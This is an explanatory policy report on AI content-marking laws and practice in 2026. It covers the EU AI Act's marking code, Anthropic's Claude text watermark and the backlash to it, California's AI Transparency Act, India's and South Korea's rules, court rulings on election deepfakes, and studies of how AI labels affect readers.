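About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, about half of them small and new companies. The European Commission later listed 95 signatories for the section on marking and 192 for the section on labels; some organisations signed both. Signatories to the marking section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose models a year earlier. xAI, the image generator Midjourney and the major Chinese developers are not on the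 list.

### What Google, OpenAI and Meta do

Google was already marking text from its Gemini app and website with SynthID when it signed the code on 24 July. It named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in developing watermarks that work across systems. It also warned that adding more rules while the technology was still changing could undermine Europe's goal of becoming more competitive. The warning has some basis, since a company facing incompatible marking rules would spend money on compliance without making its marks harder to remove. But common rules also help Google by encouraging other companies to adopt its watermark.

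OpenAI marks supported images with both SynthID and C2PA metadata, and it added SynthID to supported audio on 31 July. In mid-August, its public list of supported content did not include text, though OpenAI planned to cover more types of content over time. ChatGPT had been on the market for years, so OpenAI could use the transition period until December.

As of 13 August, Search Engine Journal had found no specific text-marking policy from Meta or Microsoft, although both had signed the code. The list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to what companies have put in place.

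### Anthropic's text watermark

Anthropic's plan to mark everything that new Claude models write caused the most public argument. The company announced it in August on a help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) covered two marks, a watermark in text and signed metadata in files. UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof* described the plan as narrower than much of the press coverage suggested, because Claude does not generate audio or video and the metadata covers only certain file types.

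The help page did not explain how the watermark worked. On 14 August Anthropic said it was a version of SynthID-Text and compared it to a board game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows pi can later tell where they came from. The watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation.

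Anthropic adds the watermark to comply with European law but applies it worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit marking to the EU. It is still looking at other approaches. Users cannot switch the watermark off.

Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, objected that a writing tool should never give up any clarity or quality to hide clues about a text's origin. Anthropic had promised an "imperceptible" watermark that would not change the meaning, quality or readability of Claude's answers, and Gruber had taken this to mean that it would not influence word choice at all.

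Most of the evidence is against Gruber's complaint about quality. In Google's live test on Gemini, SynthID-Text did not significantly change users' thumbs-up ratings, although these are a crude measure of style. Uuk reports that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse. Anthropic said its own tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it published no figures. Gruber's complaint about the announcement is stronger, because customers could not judge the promise until Anthropic explained the method.

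Other writers worried more about what people would conclude from the mark than about the quality of the text. Rands in Repose's *RIP Claude* (2026), by a writer who uses Claude to edit books, objected that proofreading, translating or summarising a text could cause it to be marked even if a person had written the original. The writer planned to keep all Claude text out of future projects. Some users quoted in Business Standard's *Much deserved or threatening?* also distinguished between AI writing a text and AI processing an existing one, while others welcomed a way to identify mass-produced content.

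The risk is small for light proofreading, because a few corrected commas and verbs are unlikely to trigger a detector. It is much greater for translation, because Claude chooses every word. If an author wrote a novel in Polish and used Claude to translate it into English, the English manuscript would be marked, and the mark could not show that the story was the author's own.

Programmers had similar concerns. *Claude watermark backlash drives users to cancel subscriptions* (Shah, 2026) reports that some customers who cancelled $100-a-month plans feared that clients would ask awkward questions about marked code or documents. Anthropic reported no statistically significant rise in cancellations and said that the watermark is generally sparser in code, except in places such as comments, where the wording can vary.

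Part of this conflict comes from the way Anthropic implemented the duty. The guidelines don't require a mark on source code, and the Act exempts standard editing. But Claude uses the same process to choose words for an essay, a corrected letter and a comment in a program, and Anthropic watermarks them all. An unmarked mode for proofreading or coding might satisfy many critics, but Anthropic would have to prevent people from using it to produce ordinary text.

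The developer Guillaume Meyer soon released a tool that he says can remove the watermark. CREATe, a research centre for copyright and the creative economy, wrote on its blog that such a tool was inevitable. The code's ban on removal tools applies only to signatories, and Article 50, unlike China's labelling rules, does not prohibit users from removing a mark. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, and questions whether the result is still AI-generated text.

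The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that Claude's watermark is meant to fulfil Anthropic's duty as a provider and does not settle whether a customer must tell readers that AI was used. A company that publishes a Claude-written report on public health in the EU must still either label it as AI-generated or have a human review it, with someone taking editorial responsibility.

### After 2 December 2026

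The transition period ended on 2 December. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) notes that a ban on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material took effect the same day. Labelling such material would do little to help its victims. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains that a provider that fails to mark its output faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking the new ban is €35 million or 7%.

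Anthropic had extended its watermark to older models by 3 December. Its help page listed 19 models, including Claude Opus 3 from 2024. For six of them, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. Developers who build products on Claude often adjust these settings, so some of their output may still be effectively unmarked. An authority would have to decide whether Anthropic could feasibly make the watermark more reliable.

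Anthropic has also addressed some of the writers' complaints. The help page now shows which models carry the mark, and anyone can check a file's metadata with a free tool. But the text detector is still in private preview, open to eligible organisations such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, and to selected companies that must check their own Claude output. The code permits this restriction, which generally prevents individual authors from checking whether a manuscript would be flagged.

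Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to bring into compliance because their developers cannot add a watermark to copies people have already downloaded. A company that offers a chatbot based on an old open-weight model is itself a provider and has had to mark the chatbot's output since 2 December at the latest. The duty is much harder to enforce against an anonymous user who runs the same model at home. Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, which both release open-weight models, have signed the code.

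Companies that have not signed face the same deadline and fines. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), published two days after the deadline, advises businesses to work out where they use generative AI and whether they are providers or deployers in each case.

National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Signatories have agreed to open their marks and detectors to these authorities on a reasoned request, which would let an authority check a text watermark that outsiders could not confirm. No fine for missing marks was publicly known by 5 December.

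## Marking laws in the United States, India and South Korea, and what platforms do with the marks

California's marking law began to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's marking duty, but it does not require marks on text. From January 2027, California also bars large platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data from uploads. India and South Korea introduced their own rules earlier in 2026.

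### California's AI Transparency Act

The California Legislature has twice amended its *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024). In October 2025, AB 853 postponed the Act's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for platforms, camera makers and websites that host AI models. On 30 September 2026, SB 1000 (text in CalMatters, 2026) rewrote the duties of AI providers, less than two months after they had taken effect.

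| | As passed in 2024 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of generative AI with more than a million monthly visitors or users | Providers of any generative AI that the public can use in California |
| Visible label | Providers must offer users the option of adding one | No duty |
| Hidden mark | On images, video and audio that the system creates | Also on content that it alters, apart from minor edits such as cropping |
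| Free checking tool | Each provider runs its own | A provider may send users to another company's tool |
| Customer who disables the mark | Provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours | Provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the customer, who then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it |

The law defines generative AI as including systems that write text, so the maker of a text-only chatbot is a covered provider. But the duties to mark content and offer a checking tool mention only images, video and audio. An earlier version of the bill would have required the tool to cover text too, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Read literally, the final law requires the maker of a text-only chatbot to offer a tool for checking images even though its system can't generate them, but a court would probably not enforce this.

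The hidden mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It can contain this information or link to a permanent website that does. The link option helps providers that use watermarks, which can hold only a little information.

The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Neither metadata nor current watermarks fully meet that description, but providers can still comply because the duty applies only to the extent technically feasible. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the law does not name C2PA, but the mark must follow or work with widely recognised industry standards.

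Anyone must be able to use the checking tool for free by uploading a file or pasting a link. SB 1000 lets providers restrict access to prevent malicious use.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, the penalty for a full year would be about $1.8 million. The law no longer has a million-user threshold, so it covers both Google, which could easily pay that sum, and a student with a small image generator online, who could not.

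Until 2029, SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly to assist disabled people. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that SB 1000 also narrowed an entertainment exemption, which had covered films, television and streaming and now covers only video games without user-made content.

California still requires visible labels in narrower cases. From January 2027, advertisers must disclose when a prominent performer in an advertisement is synthetic, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026).

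From 1 January 2027, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required marks. The rule could make older image generators harder to find, but it does not affect copies that people already have. Someone who downloads a compliant model may also be able to switch the marking off.

From 2028, makers of new models of camera, phone and voice recorder must offer users a hidden mark that records the manufacturer, the device and the time. The mark must be on by default and is meant to help people prove that a recording is real. Nikon's trouble with a signed fake picture of a flying pug suggests that manufacturers will need to test these features carefully.

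The chairs of the group that drafted the EU code's marking rules call the California and EU regimes aligned in a California State Senate press release, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). The two regimes are similar on pictures and sound, but a company that marked only what California requires could still break EU law by leaving its AI-generated text unmarked.

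### India's labels and three-hour deadline

India's rules took effect on 20 February 2026, ten days after the government issued them. JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026) explains that they cover audio, images and video that appear real and show a person or event in a way people are likely to take for genuine. They cover text only if it produces a false document or record. Routine editing and good-faith teaching material are exempt.

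Services that let people create or share synthetic content must use technical measures to block unlawful kinds, such as intimate images made without consent. They must label the rest prominently, with a spoken notice at the start of audio. The draft rules would have required the label to cover at least 10% of the picture or playing time, but the final rules only require it to be easy to notice.

As far as technically feasible, the services must also embed permanent metadata or another technical record of origin, including a unique identifier. They may not let users remove or suppress this record. Platforms with more than 5 million registered users must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check their answers and label the uploads they find to be synthetic. A platform that knowingly fails to act can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

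WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video evidence, argues in *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) that detection tools are too unreliable for enforcing the rules. A platform could flag genuine footage of police violence as synthetic, and the rules give the person who filmed it no appeal. WITNESS also objects that each service can invent its own metadata format, which other platforms may be unable to read. The rules don't require a cryptographic signature, which makes their ban on tampering hard to enforce.

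The same package shortened the deadline for obeying official removal orders from 36 hours to three, and the deadline for acting on complaints about intimate images from 24 hours to two. Speed matters for intimate images because each new viewer adds to the harm, but the three-hour limit applies to all kinds of unlawful content, including alleged defamation. Removing a post to comply preserves a platform's legal protection, which it may lose if it takes too long to investigate, so removal is usually the safer choice.

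Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. These figures do not show how many items were synthetic. Much of the increase is probably due to another February amendment, which requires large platforms to automatically find and block exact copies of removed material.

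On 5 October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court held that users must receive a copy of a removal order when the platform does, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). In November an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the automated blocking rule. The court adjourned the case until 18 January 2027.

### South Korea's law without fines, for now

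South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and clearly label output that is hard to distinguish from reality. The maximum fine for failing to label is 30 million won, about $20,400, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*.

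The duty applies to AI businesses, so a person who posts a picture made with someone else's generator does not have to label it. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that the decree allows more flexible labelling for content inside a service than for content that leaves it. For example, a chatbot could show a notice on the screen, but a downloaded video must itself carry a mark. A machine-readable mark is enough for such files if the company also tells the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made them.

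*South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the government will wait at least a year before it starts fact-finding investigations or imposes fines, so the earliest date for either is 22 January 2027. The delay gives small companies time to adapt, but it also means nobody yet knows how strictly the authorities will interpret "clearly".

### What the hidden mark reveals

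| Rules | That AI was used | Company or system | Time | Unique identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, for files | Yes | Whoever signed the metadata | Yes | Not required |
| China | Yes | Producer and latest distributor | Not required | Yes |
| California | Yes, and whether it created or altered the content | Company, system and version | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | Service used, through the identifier | Not required | Yes |
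| South Korea | Yes | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Suppose an anonymous critic of the Indian government uses an app to make a realistic satirical video of a minister. An identifier shared by every file from the app would show only which app the critic used, but if each file has its own identifier, the app's records may link the video to an account. WITNESS warns that nothing in the Indian rules stops the government from ordering a company to make that link. The rules also allow a service to disclose a user's identity to someone who complains as a victim, without first warning the user.

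In California, the checking tool may not reveal personal information unless the person concerned has expressly agreed, and providers may not keep or sell personal information from the files that people check. These rules protect the maker of a picture from strangers, but much less from an investigator with a court order, because SB 1000 does not restrict the records that a provider keeps when it generates the picture.

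Unique identifiers allow software to find a stored copy of metadata that a platform has stripped, and they could help the victim of a fake intimate image trace it to the service that made it. But a law meant only to ensure people are told that AI was used does not need to require them, and Anthropic's text watermark works without them.

### Election deepfakes and compelled speech

US courts have been hostile to laws against election deepfakes. In August 2025 the federal judge John Mendez struck down two California laws from 2024, in cases brought by the satirist Christopher Kohls, the social media company X and others. Kohls had made a parody campaign advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice.

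One of the laws, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. The other, AB 2839, prohibited people from distributing such content near an election, and Mendez held that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

AB 2839 exempted labelled satire, but the label had to be as large as the largest text in the video. When Mendez first suspended most of the law in 2024, he accepted that such a label would have filled Kohls's screen and treated it as compelled speech. He kept a requirement for spoken notices in audio-only messages, which suggests that he objected to the burden of the label as well as to the compulsion.

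In early 2026 a federal court in Hawaii struck down the state's election deepfake law in a case brought by The Babylon Bee, a satirical website. In January 2025 a judge in Minnesota had refused to suspend a similar law, but on procedural grounds. Both are trial court decisions, so they do not bind courts in other states.

The compelled speech argument is much stronger against visible labels than against machine-readable marks. A visible label forces speakers to add words to their message and can ruin a joke, while metadata or a watermark does not change what the audience sees or hears. California also imposes the marking duty on the company that makes the tool, which is not expressing its own opinions when a customer generates a picture. Since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, courts have been more lenient towards rules that make businesses disclose purely factual, uncontroversial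 information in advertising. A provider's name and the time of creation are factual, but a court would have to extend the principle beyond advertising.

However, the Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre* (1995), and even a hidden identifier could discourage anonymous speech if it leads to a named account. California's platform duty is also more open to constitutional challenge than its marking duty, because platforms must show provenance information to their users. No US court appears to have ruled on whether machine-readable marks have a different constitutional status from visible labels.

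### A marked file on a platform

To pass a mark on to viewers, a platform has to read it before converting the upload to another format, save the mark or its contents, and display the result. *The Washington Post* tested this in October 2025 by uploading a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora, which carried C2PA metadata, to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

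Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month, with 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled about 30% of the posts. Pinterest performed best, labelling 55%. Google and Meta did not reliably label content made with their own AI tools.

The posts were not a random sample of what people upload, so the true share of AI content with a label could be higher or lower. But companies in both tests had publicly promised to support marking, which makes the results hard to excuse. Both tests took place before the EU and Californian marking duties began, and nobody appears to have repeated them on a similar scale since. In China, a legal duty to check for marks has not stopped unlabelled AI videos from circulating.

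California's platform duty addresses this failure directly. From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users must:

- detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard;
- tell users whether such data is available and, where applicable, which AI system or camera made the file;
- let users inspect the data;
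- avoid knowingly removing it, to the extent technically feasible.

The information must be clear and conspicuous, so a notice buried in a description might not be enough. A platform probably does not have to look for a company's private watermark if no standards body has adopted its format, and it does not have to guess whether an unmarked file is synthetic. A Sora video with intact metadata should therefore get a notice, but a screen recording of it may not.

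In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act imposes no equivalent duty on a platform that only hosts other people's files. The Digital Services Act lists labelling deepfakes among the measures the largest platforms can take against systemic risks. A provider could therefore mark every picture as the AI Act requires and have little control over whether viewers learn of the marks.

### What labels do to readers

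When a platform labels only some AI-generated pictures, the absence of a label is weak evidence that a picture is real. If 200 of 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and the platform labels 30% of those and none of the real ones, 60 pictures carry labels. Of the other 940, 140 are AI-generated, or about 15%. The share in the whole feed is 20%, so a missing label lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated by only about five percentage points.

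Readers who know that a platform labels AI pictures may even assume it has checked the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found a similar effect with fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines. They showed people a mixture of true and false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, people rated the other false headlines as more accurate than they otherwise would have. The warnings concerned truth, whereas an AI label concerns origin, so the effect may not carry over fully.

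Labels can also reduce trust in accurate content. Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on headlines with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain (*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation*, 2024). The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Much of it came from people assuming that AI had written the whole article, which suggests that a label should specify what AI did. The EU's tests of its labelling icon also support this.

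Labeling a message as AI-generated does not necessarily make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told some people that an AI had written the message and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten people believed the labels. An argument can be sound whoever wrote it, which makes this result less troubling.

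Fake recordings are different because their force depends on the event having happened. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. The confession still influenced many viewers' judgments of the person's guilt, even if they had seen a warning and believed it. A label may therefore be too weak a remedy for a fake that could ruin someone's reputation, and removal or a penalty for the maker may be necessary.

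The problem with unlabelled content may be easier to reduce. In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified. People could then tell that an unmarked headline had not been checked, and false headlines without warnings no longer gained credibility. California's requirement for cameras could eventually have a similar effect for photographs, if platforms display the cameras' marks as well as those of AI generators.
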